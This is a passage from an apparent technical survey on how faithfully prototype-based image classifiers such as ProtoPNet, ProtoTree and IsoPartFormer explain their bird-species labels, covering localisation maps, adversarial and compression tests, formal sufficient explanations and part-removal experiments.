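A misplaced box can make a sound network look biased. CUB supplies the outline of the bird in every photograph, so Xu-Darme and colleagues could check whether the marked pixels lay on the bird. They counted a patch as background if less than 5 per cent of it overlapped the bird. With ProtoTree's own display, 35.4 per cent of the prototypes and 51.9 per cent of the matched patches in test images counted as background. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5 per cent, and only one prototype still counted as background. Someone who judged this network by its boxes would have concluded that it often recognised birds by branches and leaves. Another ProtoTree seemed to tell a gray catbird from a black tern by a green leaf, but that finding also came from such a display and needs checking with a finer method.

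The 0.5 per cent figure is probably too favourable, though. It is based on the 2 per cent of pixels that PRP ranked highest, but ProtoTree's scores fell below a fifth of their original value only after about 7 per cent of the photograph had turned black. The pixels beyond that top 2 per cent may include some background. In one example, the original display showed only tree branches. The finer methods showed that the network was using the bird, though it may have used the branches too.

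Some of ProtoPNet's apparent bias was probably real as well. Even though the photographs were cropped, 15.4 per cent of its prototypes counted as background in the original display and 10.0 per cent with PRP when the base network was VGG-19. With ResNet-50, the figures were 2.1 and 1.4 per cent.

Coarse maps can also hide a fault. Gautam and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on photographs that included horses with a photographer's watermark at the bottom. For one horse prototype, the display marked the lower left corner, which contained both grass and the watermark, so viewers could not tell which the network had used. PRP assigned most of the relevance to the watermark. On a test photograph, ProtoPNet's map for the same prototype covered almost the whole image, while PRP again highlighted the watermark. Grass is a plausible clue to a horse, but the watermark would not help the network recognize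 horses in other people's photographs.

Finer maps do not always make a match easier to understand. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) examined a prototype that showed the neck of a rusty blackbird. In the test images closest to it, the area of highest similarity varied between the eye, the beak and the neck. A prototype of a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles. The researchers attribute these mismatches to the enlargement of the map, but the prototypes may also have responded to several different parts.

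PRP did not settle such cases. For one red-breasted merganser prototype, the box showed the back of the head, but PRP highlighted the beak. PRP also tended to favour nearby edges. This is another reason to be cautious about the 0.5 per cent, because when a bird is photographed against a blurred background, most of the sharp edges are on the bird.

### Changing only what lies outside the box

A deletion test examines the pixels a display marks as important. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested the unmarked pixels instead. For each test photograph in CUB, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew a box around the highest 10 per cent of values in its enlarged map. An optimiser then altered only the pixels outside the box, in up to 40 small steps, to lower the score as far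 as possible. If the score depended only on pixels inside the box, these changes would not affect it.

They measured how far the box moved as the percentage of the old and new boxes' combined area that the two did not share. They also recorded how far the score fell, how many prototypes of other species overtook it, and how accuracy changed. The table gives average percentages for the original networks and, after the arrow, for networks trained with Sacha and colleagues' proposed remedy.

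| Network | Shift of the box | Fall in score | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 → 8.5 | 23.7 → 1.7 | 68.2 → 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 → 9.0 | 3.4 → 0.1 | 75.8 → 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 → 30.0 | 11.2 → 8.4 | 76.0 → 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 → 20.7 | 6.5 → 1.7 | 70.4 → 78.0 |

The original ProtoPNet's highest score fell by almost a quarter, although no pixel in the boxed region had changed. On average, the number of other species' prototypes that outscored the prototype rose by 13.5, and accuracy fell from 76.4 to 68.2 per cent. TesNet's scores were much steadier, and remained so when Sacha and colleagues removed the training terms specific to TesNet. The likely reason is therefore that TesNet, unlike ProtoPNet, does not score patches by their distance from a prototype.

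The remedy passes each training photograph through the network a second time with everything outside the active region masked, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. It also covers parts of half the training photographs with grey or noisy rectangles. ProtoPNet's accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at about 76.5 per cent, and the second pass made training take about 40 per cent longer. The random rectangles alone reduced the fall in ProtoPNet's score from 23.7 to 5.0 per cent and raised its accuracy to 78.6 per cent, so an engineer might well try them first.

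These figures describe a worst case. They show how far the surroundings can move a score when an optimiser searches for harmful changes, which an ordinary photograph doesn't contain. Removing the surroundings can show how much a network normally relies on them.

### Regions on their own in vision transformers

The surroundings matter even more in vision transformers, because attention lets every patch draw on all the others. After a few layers, the latent vector at the bird's head also carries information about its wings and the background. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much prototype networks depend on this information from other patches. For each region shown in an explanation, they removed all other patches from the input and ran the network on that region alone. They then retrained the last layers on isolated regions, because the networks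 had never been given any before. The table gives accuracy on CUB in per cent.

| Network | Whole image | Regions alone | Regions alone, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet on a transformer | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| Clusters of pretrained patches (Zhu and colleagues) | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 |

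After retraining, PDiscoFormer, which divides the bird into a fixed set of parts, came within four points of its original accuracy. Most of its loss therefore came from unfamiliar input, and its parts alone contain nearly enough information for its labels. ProtoPNet recovered much less, so the regions it displays do not contain enough information for the labels it gives, at least not in a form that the retrained layers could use. ProtoViT's accuracy rose to 44.8 per cent when Tomczyk and colleagues substituted parts from their own method, so its collapse was probably partly due to the choice of regions.

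Their network, IsoPartFormer, prevents the leak by encoding each part of the bird separately. It divides the bird into six parts without using part labels. Some evidence comes from a combination of two parts, such as a dark head with a pale breast, so the network also computes a term for each of the 15 pairs and credits it to the pair. The class score is the sum of the part and pair terms.

On CUB, IsoPartFormer reached 91.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.6 for the same model with full attention. Restricting attention lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points across three datasets and two model sizes. IsoPartFormer is more accurate than the networks in the table, but its largest version uses a much larger base network, so comparing it with its own unrestricted version is fairer.

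A person who looks at IsoPartFormer's head part therefore knows that its evidence came from the head. But they can't tell whether it came from the colour, the outline or a pattern too faint to notice, because each part still passes through dozens of layers that people can't interpret.

### When the network and a person disagree about likeness

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that people can understand ProtoPNet's matches only if two patches are similar for the network exactly when they look similar to a person. They reason from how people explain things to one another, where pointing to a likeness gives a reason only if the listener finds the two things alike for the same reason. Otherwise, a person would have to understand the network's latent vectors, which nobody can read.

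No network could meet this condition exactly, because people disagree about similarity and change their judgements depending on the alternatives they are shown. The condition is more useful as a guide to two kinds of error. The network can give a high score to patches that look different to people, or a low score to patches that look the same, and Hoffmann and colleagues produced both errors.

To produce a high score for the wrong patch, they took photographs that ProtoPNet labelled correctly and chose a prototype that it matched in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. An optimiser then searched for noise that would increase

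average similarity at a new place − average similarity at the old place

while changing each colour value by no more than 8 on a scale of 255. People cannot see such small changes. In one photograph, the head prototype moved to the bird's stomach and scored even higher there than it had on the head. The labels of the altered photographs in these examples remained correct, so a check of accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

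They also measured how often such an attack works. For 200 correctly labelled photographs, they tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes to another place and counted a success if at least one moved. The attack succeeded on 99.5 per cent of the photographs with ResNet-18 and on 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34. Requiring only one success in five attempts is lenient, but at these rates most photographs were easy to attack.

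The other experiment used JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller and leaves faint traces in the image. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random, heavily compressed their training photographs and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. They then tested the network on photographs of the compressed species, with and without the traces. The two versions looked almost the same to people, but in the examples shown the similarity scores dropped sharply when the traces were missing. The order of the prototypes also changed, so the scores did not all fall by the same proportion.

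The network had evidently learned to treat the traces as a sign of certain species. With ResNet-18, it labelled 80.2 per cent of the test photographs correctly when they were compressed as in training, but only 44.8 per cent when none were compressed. An ordinary ProtoPNet scored 75.8 per cent, less than the higher figure, probably because the network could use the traces to rule out half the species. The lower figure is about what one would expect if the network misjudged nearly all birds of the compressed species. Its explanations would not have revealed the problem, since they showed crops of birds in which the traces are too faint to notice.

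Ordinary changes to a photograph can also disturb the matches. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head and found that two of the three closest prototypes belonged to other species. When they rotated the photograph by 25 degrees, one of the three was a piece of background from another species. ProtoTree followed the same path through its tree in both cases. This is only one photograph, but cropping and rotation are far more common in practice than noise designed by an optimiser.

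### Finding out why a prototype matches

If a crop can match for an invisible reason, a person needs some way to find the reason. The method by which Nauta and colleagues showed that webbed feet had matched for their redness offers one. It alters one visual property of a photograph at a time:

- For hue, it shifts all the colours, so that a blue bird turns purple.
- For saturation, it blends the photograph with a grey copy.
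- For contrast, it blends the photograph with a uniform grey.
- For shape, it bends the image along a wave.
- For texture, it applies a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps the outlines.

Changing hue strongly and texture weakly would make hue look more important than it is. Nauta and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of each alteration until all five moved the latent vectors of the training images by the same average distance. The importance of a property for one match is how much the similarity score falls when that property is altered, measured at the same position in the grid.

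They also computed an average importance for each prototype over all training images. A plain average would be misleading, because altering a photograph that does not contain the part hardly changes its score. They weighted each image by its original score:

importance = Σ (original score × fall in score) / Σ original score

Suppose changing the hue lowers one photograph's score from 4 to 3 but leaves another's at 1 because the part is absent. The plain average of the drops is 0.5. Weighting each drop by the photograph's original score gives (4 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 5, or 0.8, which better reflects photographs that contain the part.

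The importance of hue, shape and texture varied widely across the 2,000 prototypes, while saturation and contrast had only moderate influence. One prototype appeared to show a red eye, but hue mattered little to it. The photographs of other species that matched it best had dark and light stripes around the eye, and some had black eyes. Those matches would have baffled a viewer who thought the prototype represented a red eye, and the viewer might have lost trust in the network even though it had found a real pattern.

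The average can be misleading for a particular decision. One prototype depended mainly on shape on average, but some test photographs matched it because of their hue, texture or contrast. Nauta and colleagues report that the averages hardly differed between training and test images, although their p-values, far below one in 100,000, would normally indicate a difference.

The five properties also overlap, since a filter that removes texture can soften an outline. The method alters the whole photograph, so it does not rely on a box that may be badly placed, but it cannot show where the important colour was. If the score falls after a change of hue, the cause could be the colour of the bird's feet or of the water around them. PRP could help to separate these possibilities, so the two methods are more informative together.

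### Birds explained by cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, went further and replaced the displayed examples. They used ProtoViT, which compares image patches with prototypes by cosine similarity and, like ProtoPNet, replaces its learned prototypes with real patches by projection. After training the model on birds, they replaced each prototype with the latent vector of the most similar patch from photographs of cars, then fine-tuned the model. The resulting model classified bird species but displayed parts of cars as explanations.

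Accuracy on birds fell from 87.2 to 85.7 per cent with the best of three base networks, from 86.1 to 83.6 with the second, and from 84.5 to 77.8 with the smallest. The choice of car patches mattered. The best network reached only 74.5 per cent when Baniecki and Biecek used car photographs in the projection step during training and assigned them to bird species at random.

Accuracy stays steady after projection because the class scores depend on the latent vectors, not on how the stored patches look to people. The method picks the car patch whose vector is closest in direction to the old prototype, and fine-tuning can make up for much of the remaining difference. Steady accuracy is therefore good evidence that projection has not harmed the predicted labels, but it is no evidence that the displayed patches help anyone understand them.

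Some of the matches look reasonable. The label "least auklet" rested mainly on the likeness between the bird's eye and a headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. Black wings matched black car doors, and orange plumage matched orange paint. Baniecki and Biecek warn that a viewer who explains a match by such likenesses is only guessing, and that people guess in the same way when the prototypes are birds. The guess is harder to doubt with birds because people expect one bird to resemble another.

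They conclude that prototype networks are at most explainable and deserve no more trust in high-stakes decisions than ordinary networks. The experiment supports only part of this conclusion, which contradicts Rudin's case for building the explanation into the model. Somebody had to substitute the cars deliberately, and anyone who looked at the prototypes would notice them. A network trained in the usual way displays the nearest patch from the right species, and that patch may well be informative. The experiment does refute the idea that an accurate network with built-in prototypes must use features that its prototypes show.

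Baniecki and Biecek also note that PIP-Net has no projection step, so this particular substitution cannot affect it. They expect concept bottleneck models to be safer still because those models use named attributes. This seems optimistic, since an attribute's score can also carry information not covered by its name.

### How much the failures matter in practice

Several of these failures depend on conditions that seldom arise by accident. The noise that moved a match from a head to a stomach came from an optimiser with full access to the network, and a camera would not produce it. Hoffmann and colleagues say that ProtoPNet usually gives understandable explanations, and they call their work a call for caution. Still, people consult explanations partly to catch unusual errors, so it matters that explanations can fail on unusual inputs while the label stays correct.

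The compression experiment is closer to what happens in practice. The researchers added the compression traces to the images of half the species, but something similar can happen whenever training images come from several sources. If one hospital supplies most of the scans of a disease and its scanner leaves a characteristic noise, a network may learn the noise. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that noise in magnetic resonance and ultrasound images would have such effects, but they did not test this.

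Training can make the matches more robust, but it lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on how specific the threat is. Adversarial training adds harmful noise to the training images so that the network learns to withstand it. With ResNet-18, it reduced the success rate of the head-to-stomach attack from 99.5 to 34.0 per cent, but accuracy fell from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent. With ResNet-34, the success rate fell from 93.0 to 27.0 per cent and accuracy from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent. Few people would accept such a large loss of accuracy for better explanations.

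Protecting the network against compression traces did much less harm to accuracy. Hoffmann and colleagues gave every training image a 50 per cent chance of compression, so the traces no longer indicated the species. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs was then 76.3 per cent with ResNet-18, slightly above the ordinary ProtoPNet, and 77.7 per cent with ResNet-34, about two points below it. Removing the traces still changed the similarity scores somewhat, but less than before. This remedy works only for disturbances that the engineer has anticipated.

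When a network matches a bird's head to a bird's stomach, a viewer can see the mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues are more concerned about medicine, where researchers may hope to learn about a disease from the patterns a network has found. If nobody yet knows what a pattern should look like, a viewer can't tell from the picture that a match is absurd.

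## Checking how much each element counts

A person who is satisfied that a prototype matched the right pixels for a visible reason still needs to know how much that match contributed to the label. Displays usually rank the matches by similarity score and show only the top ten, although the bird network of Chen and colleagues has 2,000 prototypes. The network multiplies each score by a weight, so a lower-ranked match can contribute more than a higher-ranked one, and matches that aren't shown can determine the label.

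### The same best match with opposite labels

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The network divides a photograph into four patches and compares each with five prototypes. The prototypes have names only to make the example easier to follow.

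| Patch | Emperor beak | Emperor neck patch | Black back, white belly | Royal beak | Royal crest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| top right | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| bottom right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| highest score | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

As in ProtoPNet, only the highest score in each column counts. Multiplying these scores by the weights gives the contributions to each class:

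| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Contribution to emperor | Contribution to royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Class score | | | | 47 | 115 |

An explanation limited to the best match can stay the same even when the network's decision changes. For the bird labelled a royal penguin, it would show the royal beak with its score of 8, which looks like a good reason for the label. Another photograph could have the scores 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The royal penguin's score would still be 115, but the emperor penguin's would rise to 60 + 70 + 7 = 137. The network would then label the bird an emperor penguin, although the best match would still be a royal beak with a score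 of 8.

Showing only the two highest-scoring matches would not reveal each element's share of the score either. In the royal penguin photograph, those matches are the royal beak and the emperor neck patch, and the neck patch is evidence for the other species. The display would omit the royal crest, which supplies about a quarter of the winning score.

### Explanations that guarantee the label

The royal beak alone does not settle the label, so one can ask which facts would. A sufficient explanation is a set of stated facts about an input that guarantees the same label for every input sharing them. Researchers have mostly built such explanations from pixels, which requires expensive automatic provers and gives the reader a list of pixels. Soria and colleagues state facts about latent vectors instead, such as "the royal beak prototype scored 8". Their condition is:

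for every input x, if x satisfies the stated facts, then the label of x is c

where c is the label of the original photograph.

The simplest method starts from the usual display, a top-k explanation, which lists the k best-matching prototypes with their exact scores. Every other score must then lie between 0 and the lowest score on the list. To test whether the list is sufficient, the algorithm computes the worst case for each rival class. It gives each unlisted prototype the highest possible score if its weight favours the rival and a score of 0 if its weight favours the predicted class. If the predicted class still wins against every rival, the list is sufficient. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the next best match and repeats the test.

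In the royal penguin photograph, if the explanation lists only the royal beak, all other scores could be as high as 8. The worst case is 8 for the emperor beak, the neck patch and the belly, and 0 for the royal crest. The emperor then wins by 216 to 120. Adding the neck patch's score of 3 lowers the limit for the remaining prototypes to 3. The worst case is now 81 for the emperor and 95 for the royal penguin, so listing these two prototypes guarantees the label.

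This guaranteed list still omits the crest. It includes the neck patch, which counts against the label, because the patch's low score limits the scores of everything ranked below it. A sufficient explanation can therefore guarantee the label without showing how much each element counts. To see that, a person needs each element's contribution to the predicted class and to that class's closest rival.

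Soria and colleagues' other constructions use the positions of the prototypes in latent space. Their explanations state distances between particular patches and particular prototypes. For a patch z, a listed prototype p and an unlisted prototype q, the triangle inequality gives:

|d(z,p) − d(p,q)| ≤ d(z,q) ≤ d(z,p) + d(p,q)

Prototypes do not change from one photograph to the next, so the distance between the two prototypes is known. Suppose a patch lies 0.1 from the royal beak prototype, which lies 1 from the emperor beak prototype. The patch must then lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from the emperor beak prototype, which corresponds to a ProtoPNet score between 0.60 and 0.80. One stated distance therefore limits the patch's scores for all other prototypes, but the limits can be very loose. If both known distances were 1, the third distance could be anything from 0, a perfect match, to 2.

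Each prototype's score is its best match over all patches, so if the explanation gives no distance for even one patch, that patch could match any prototype perfectly. The explanation therefore needs at least one patch-prototype pair for every patch, which means at least 49 pairs for a 7 by 7 grid. The algorithm adds pairs until they guarantee the label, then checks them one at a time and removes any that the guarantee doesn't need.

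Combining two stated distances can give tighter limits. Each distance places the patch on a sphere around a prototype, so the patch must lie where the two spheres meet. If both spheres have a radius of 1 and their centres are 1.6 apart, the patch lies within 0.6 of the midpoint between the prototypes. Each further distance shrinks this region or leaves it the same size. The calculation is slow and did not finish within two days on several of the larger datasets.

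### How long the guaranteed lists are

Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven datasets and measured the average length of their explanations. The table shows the results for four of them. The top-k columns give the length in prototypes, and the triangle columns give it in patch-prototype pairs.

| Dataset | Top-k, correct labels | Top-k, wrong labels | Triangle, correct labels | Triangle, wrong labels |
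|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 217 | 352 | 671 | 98,000 |
| Stanford Cars | 12 | 141 | 992 | 31,634 |
| Oxford Pets | 68 | 123 | 749 | 18,130 |
| CIFAR-10 | 37 | 62 | 7 | 19 |

Top-k explanations averaged 239 prototypes for birds and 25 for cars, counting both correctly and wrongly labelled images. Nobody can review 239 pairs of crops for one photograph. With the triangle construction, explanations for wrongly labelled birds needed all 98,000 pairs, which is the complete table of distances. The triangle construction gave shorter explanations than top-k only for very small images, such as those in CIFAR-10, where the network had a single patch.

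Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the usual ten-prototype explanations are misleading. This is plausible for birds, but averages alone cannot establish it for every dataset. Correctly labelled cars needed only 12 prototypes on average, so ten may have been enough for many of them.

They also suggest that a long explanation could be a sign of a doubtful label. Wrong labels probably need longer explanations because the predicted class often has only a small lead, so the algorithm must rule out more unfavourable combinations. The difference in length is large for cars, but for birds, 217 and 352 are close enough that the length for a single photograph may be a poor guide to whether its label is wrong. The gap between the two highest class scores might give a similar warning with almost no computation.

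### Keeping only the best matches

A different test suggests that a few prototypes are often enough to reproduce a network's decision. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, kept only the best-matching prototypes for each bird photograph, varying the number from 1 to 100, and checked whether the network still gave the same label. With ten prototypes, ProtoPNet gave the same label for most photographs, as did Deformable ProtoPNet, a variant whose prototypes can adjust to changes in a bird's pose. ProtoPool kept only 12 per cent of its labels with ten prototypes and 39 per cent with 100, although it had just 202 in total. This may be because ProtoPool's species share prototypes, so its best matches often support several species.

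Davoodi and colleagues tested whether an actual photograph keeps its label when the prototypes outside the list are removed. ProtoPNet can pass this test with ten prototypes and still need more than 200 for a guarantee, because a guarantee must hold for every combination of scores that the list permits, including combinations that no photograph would produce. For example, two nearly identical prototypes cannot have very different scores, but the worst case in the top-k construction allows them to.

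The penguins show the difference on a small scale:

| | Royal penguin photograph | Emperor penguin photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes needed to keep the same label | 1 | 3 |
| Prototypes needed to guarantee the label | 2 | 4 |

The royal penguin photograph keeps its label by 80 to 0 when only the royal beak is counted. The emperor penguin photograph loses its label when only one or two prototypes are counted and regains it with three, when the emperor leads by 130 to 80. Three prototypes still don't guarantee the label, because the unlisted crest could score up to 6, which would add 90 to the royal penguin's score and put it ahead.

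A guaranteed top-k list always passes the reduction test, because removing a prototype amounts to giving it a score of 0, which the list permits. A list can also pass the test without being guaranteed. The test is enough to check whether ten matches reproduce the model's decision on one photograph, but you need the guarantee to infer that another bird with the same ten matches will get the same label. In their experiments on whether people could guess the model's label, Davoodi and colleagues used only photographs whose label stayed the same when the prototypes were reduced to ten.

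### Guarantees for other architectures

ProtoPNet's lists are long partly because of its design. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the guarantees to networks that measure similarity in other ways. The top-k construction needs no change because it uses only the final scores and weights. The table gives the average length of the lists on CUB.

| Network | Accuracy, per cent | Prototypes needed | Share of all prototypes, per cent |
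|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9 | 314 | 16 |
| Gaussian prototypes | 81.4 | 95 | 5 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5 | 67 | 31 |
| TesNet | 86.8 | 58 | 3 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7 | 18 | 2 |

PIP-Net's lists are short partly because most of its weights are zero and none are negative, so most unlisted prototypes cannot raise a given rival class's score. Its similarity scores also sum to 1 at each patch, so if one prototype scores 0.7 there, no other can score more than 0.3. This limits unlisted prototypes more tightly than the lowest score on the list does. Another way to build the list starts with every prototype that has a positive weight for the predicted class, which fixes that class's score exactly, and then limits how high rival classes can score. On Oxford Pets, this reduced PIP-Net's average list from 131 prototypes to 30, but on CUB it made the list much longer.

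TesNet measures the distance between a patch and a prototype as the angle between them. If a patch is 20 degrees from one prototype, and that prototype is 70 degrees from a second, the patch must be between 50 and 90 degrees from the second. Its cosine similarity with the second prototype is then between 0 and 0.64. The Gaussian network gives each prototype its own width, so the calculation rescales the distances to match. For both networks, the constructions based on distances or angles ran out of time on CUB, while the top-k lists took about two seconds or less.

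These lengths vary greatly between photographs and training runs. PIP-Net's average of 18 has a standard deviation of 38, so a few very long lists probably raise the average. ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes in this study and 239 in the earlier one, although both networks labelled about 84 per cent of the birds correctly. Removing redundant prototypes after training would shorten the lists, but this study did not do so.

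The ProtoPool figure conflicts with the reduction test. If 67 prototypes guarantee the label on average, with a standard deviation of 44, most labels should stay the same when 100 prototypes remain. Davoodi and colleagues found that only 39 per cent did. Each group trained its own ProtoPool, and the conflict may come from differences in training or in how the prototypes were removed. Until someone runs both tests on the same network, neither figure should be assumed to hold for ProtoPool in general.

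### When exact sums mislead

A guarantee about similarity scores doesn't show that the displayed part produced them. The contributions in the penguin table add up to exactly 115, but they could do so even if they were credited to the wrong parts. Tomczyk and colleagues point out that contributions add up exactly in any network with a linear last layer.

Suppose a network adds 3 for a bird's head and 1 for its wing to get a class score of 4. Covering the head lowers the score only to 3.4, because the latent vector at the head's position still contains information about the rest of the bird. The original sum was correct, but the head's pixels accounted for 0.6 of the score, not 3.

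Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured this mixing in pretrained vision transformers. They trained simple classifiers to predict a bird's attributes from the latent vector of one part. The head's vector predicted wing attributes almost as well as the wing's own vector did, and vice versa. Some of this reflects natural correlation, since black heads often go with black wings. But when they encoded each part separately, so that no information could pass between parts, predictions from the wrong part became much less accurate, so correlation explained only some of the original result.

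Whether each part really makes the contribution credited to it therefore has to be tested separately from whether a few parts are enough for the label. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sorts eight published tests of faithfulness by what they measure. Some check whether the highlighted features are enough to support the label, some whether the label depends on them, and some whether the reported numbers match changes in the score. The paper proves that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, if a network can recognise a bird from either its head or its wing, the head is enough for the label, but removing it changes little. Judging how much each part counts relative to the others requires the third kind of test, which checks the reported numbers.

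### Removing one part at a time

The cleanest way to remove a part is to draw the bird without it. FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds, makes this possible for the beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. One of its tests ranks the parts by their reported importance and by how far the class score falls when each is missing. The result is:

single-deletion score = ½ + ½ · (average rank correlation)

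A rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

ProtoPNet originally scored 0.24 on this test, equivalent to a correlation of −0.52. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, traced the low score to an error in the benchmark's code. Correcting it raised the score to 0.75, a correlation of 0.50. They then replaced ProtoPNet's boxes with its similarity maps, multiplied each map by the prototype's weight and added up the values on each part of the bird. This raised the score to 0.83, a correlation of 0.66. In one example, a box covered almost the whole bird and gave the eyes an importance of 333, while the map gave them 0.

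ProtoPNet's reported proportions were therefore informative on these birds, though far from exact. The conditions were favourable because the network had learned to handle missing parts from its training images, and the drawing program could remove a wing without leaving a black patch in its place.

Tomczyk and colleagues ran a similar test on 200 real photographs from CUB, with networks based on vision transformers. They also replaced the pixels of each part with the average colour and measured how much of the part's reported evidence remained.

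| Network | Rank correlation | Evidence remaining, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoViT | 0.11 | 82.5 |
| ProtoPFormer | 0.14 | 83.7 |
| ProtoPNet on a transformer | 0.17 | 83.7 |
| Clusters of pretrained patches | 0.23 | 85.6 |
| PDiscoFormer | 0.34 | 66.0 |
| IsoPartFormer | 0.94 | 5.9 |

For most of these networks, the reported contributions hardly predicted the effect of removing a part. In ProtoPNet, more than four-fifths of the evidence credited to a part remained after the part was removed. IsoPartFormer, which encodes each part separately, did far better.

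Its figure of 0.94 comes from removing a part's patches from the input, which suits a network built to process parts separately. Replacing the pixels with the average colour gave 0.90. With this replacement, the same model trained with full attention between parts reached only 0.31. This comparison is the most convincing because the two models share their parts, prototypes and training objectives.

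When Tomczyk and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained network on birds, the version with full attention became more accurate, but its correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.31. The training objective rewards correct labels wherever the information comes from, so nothing in it keeps evidence about the wing out of the head's latent vector.

Even with separate encoding, a part's reported contribution is not quite the same as the effect of removing it, because IsoPartFormer also scores pairs of parts. It credits half of each pair's term to each member. When a part disappears, all its pairs disappear too, and the network gives the remaining pairs more weight because it averages over them. The effect of removing part u is

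Δ = own term + all pair terms with u − (E/E′ − 1) · (sum of the other pair terms)

where E is the number of pairs before the removal and E′ the number after it.

Suppose a bird has three parts, with terms of 3 for the head, 1 for the wing and 0.5 for the tail. The pair terms are 0.6 for head and wing, 0.2 for head and tail, and 0.1 for wing and tail, so the score is 5.4. The head's reported contribution is its own term plus half of each pair term that includes it, or 3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 3.4. Removing the head leaves one of the three pairs, wing and tail, whose term triples to 0.3. The score falls to 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8, a drop of 3.6, which is slightly more than the reported 3.4.

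On 500 test photographs, this formula predicted the change in the class score with an average error of 0.002, compared with an average effect of 2.7. A reader can therefore use the displayed numbers to calculate the effect of removing a part, without running the network again. No such formula exists for a network that mixes information between parts, because removing one part changes the terms of all the others.

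### Swapping parts between birds

Removing one part from IsoPartFormer's input creates an unnatural bird, and it changed the label in only 2 per cent of cases among 60 correctly labelled photographs. Replacing a part with the same part from the species the model ranked second changed the label in 14 per cent of cases, and in 60 per cent when the part was the breast and belly. When Tomczyk and colleagues replaced parts in order of their reported contribution, 97 per cent of the photographs received the second-ranked species' label, after 1.4 swaps on average. In a version of the model with ten parts, replacing a Brewer's blackbird's wing with a red-winged blackbird's, which has a red shoulder patch, changed the label to red-winged blackbird.

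Swapping a part also shows where its evidence comes from. If the head's term depends only on the head, replacing the head should change the term to match the new one. Tomczyk and colleagues made 1,040 swaps with runner-up species, both in IsoPartFormer and in its full-attention version, using only the single-part terms.

| Result of the swap, per cent | Separate parts | Full attention |
|---|---|---|
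| Swapped part favours the new species | 64.7 | 11.3 |
| Swapped part favours the original species | 3.1 | 86.3 |
| Label changes to the new species | 17.2 | 5.7 |
| Displayed terms predict the label after the swap | 100 | 84.4 |
| Displayed terms identify the most effective part to swap | 100 | 58.1 |

With full attention, a part taken from another species usually still counted as evidence for the original species, because its latent vector also contained information from the rest of the bird. Someone who always predicted "no change" would probably have been right more often than the 84.4 per cent, since only 5.7 per cent of the swaps changed the label to the new species.

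The perfect scores for separate parts follow from the design. Swapping one term in a sum does not affect the others, so the displayed terms must predict the new total. The design does not ensure that a single part resembles its own species more than a close rival, so the 64.7 per cent is an empirical result.

All these tests keep the original division of the bird into parts. In practice, the system uses the whole image to find the bird, crop the photograph and divide the bird into parts before it encodes them. When Tomczyk and colleagues repeated these steps after covering a part, the crop moved in 42 per cent of cases. The rank correlation between reported and actual effects fell from 0.93 to 0.62 for IsoPartFormer, and from 0.37 to 0.06 for the version with full attention. Putting the bird on a background from another photograph changed the label in 21.5 per cent of cases for IsoPartFormer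 and 18.5 per cent for the version with full attention. The displayed contributions cannot account for these changes, because they describe the parts only after the system has chosen them.

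## Testing whether people can judge prototype explanations

The checks so far compare an explanation with the network's own calculation. An explanation can pass all of them and still mean nothing to the person reading it, so researchers also test explanations on people. Most participants are lay people recruited online, who cannot tell a Brewer's sparrow from a clay-colored sparrow. Researchers have therefore mainly used five tasks that require no knowledge of birds.

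| Task | Answer that counts as right |
|---|---|
| Rate how alike two image regions look | none, but researchers can compare the ratings with the network's scores |
| Accept or reject a prediction | accept it if the network was correct |
| Pick the correct prediction among several | the true class |
| Guess the network's output | the class the network chose, even if it was wrong |
| Find a prototype in a new photograph | the region where the network located it |

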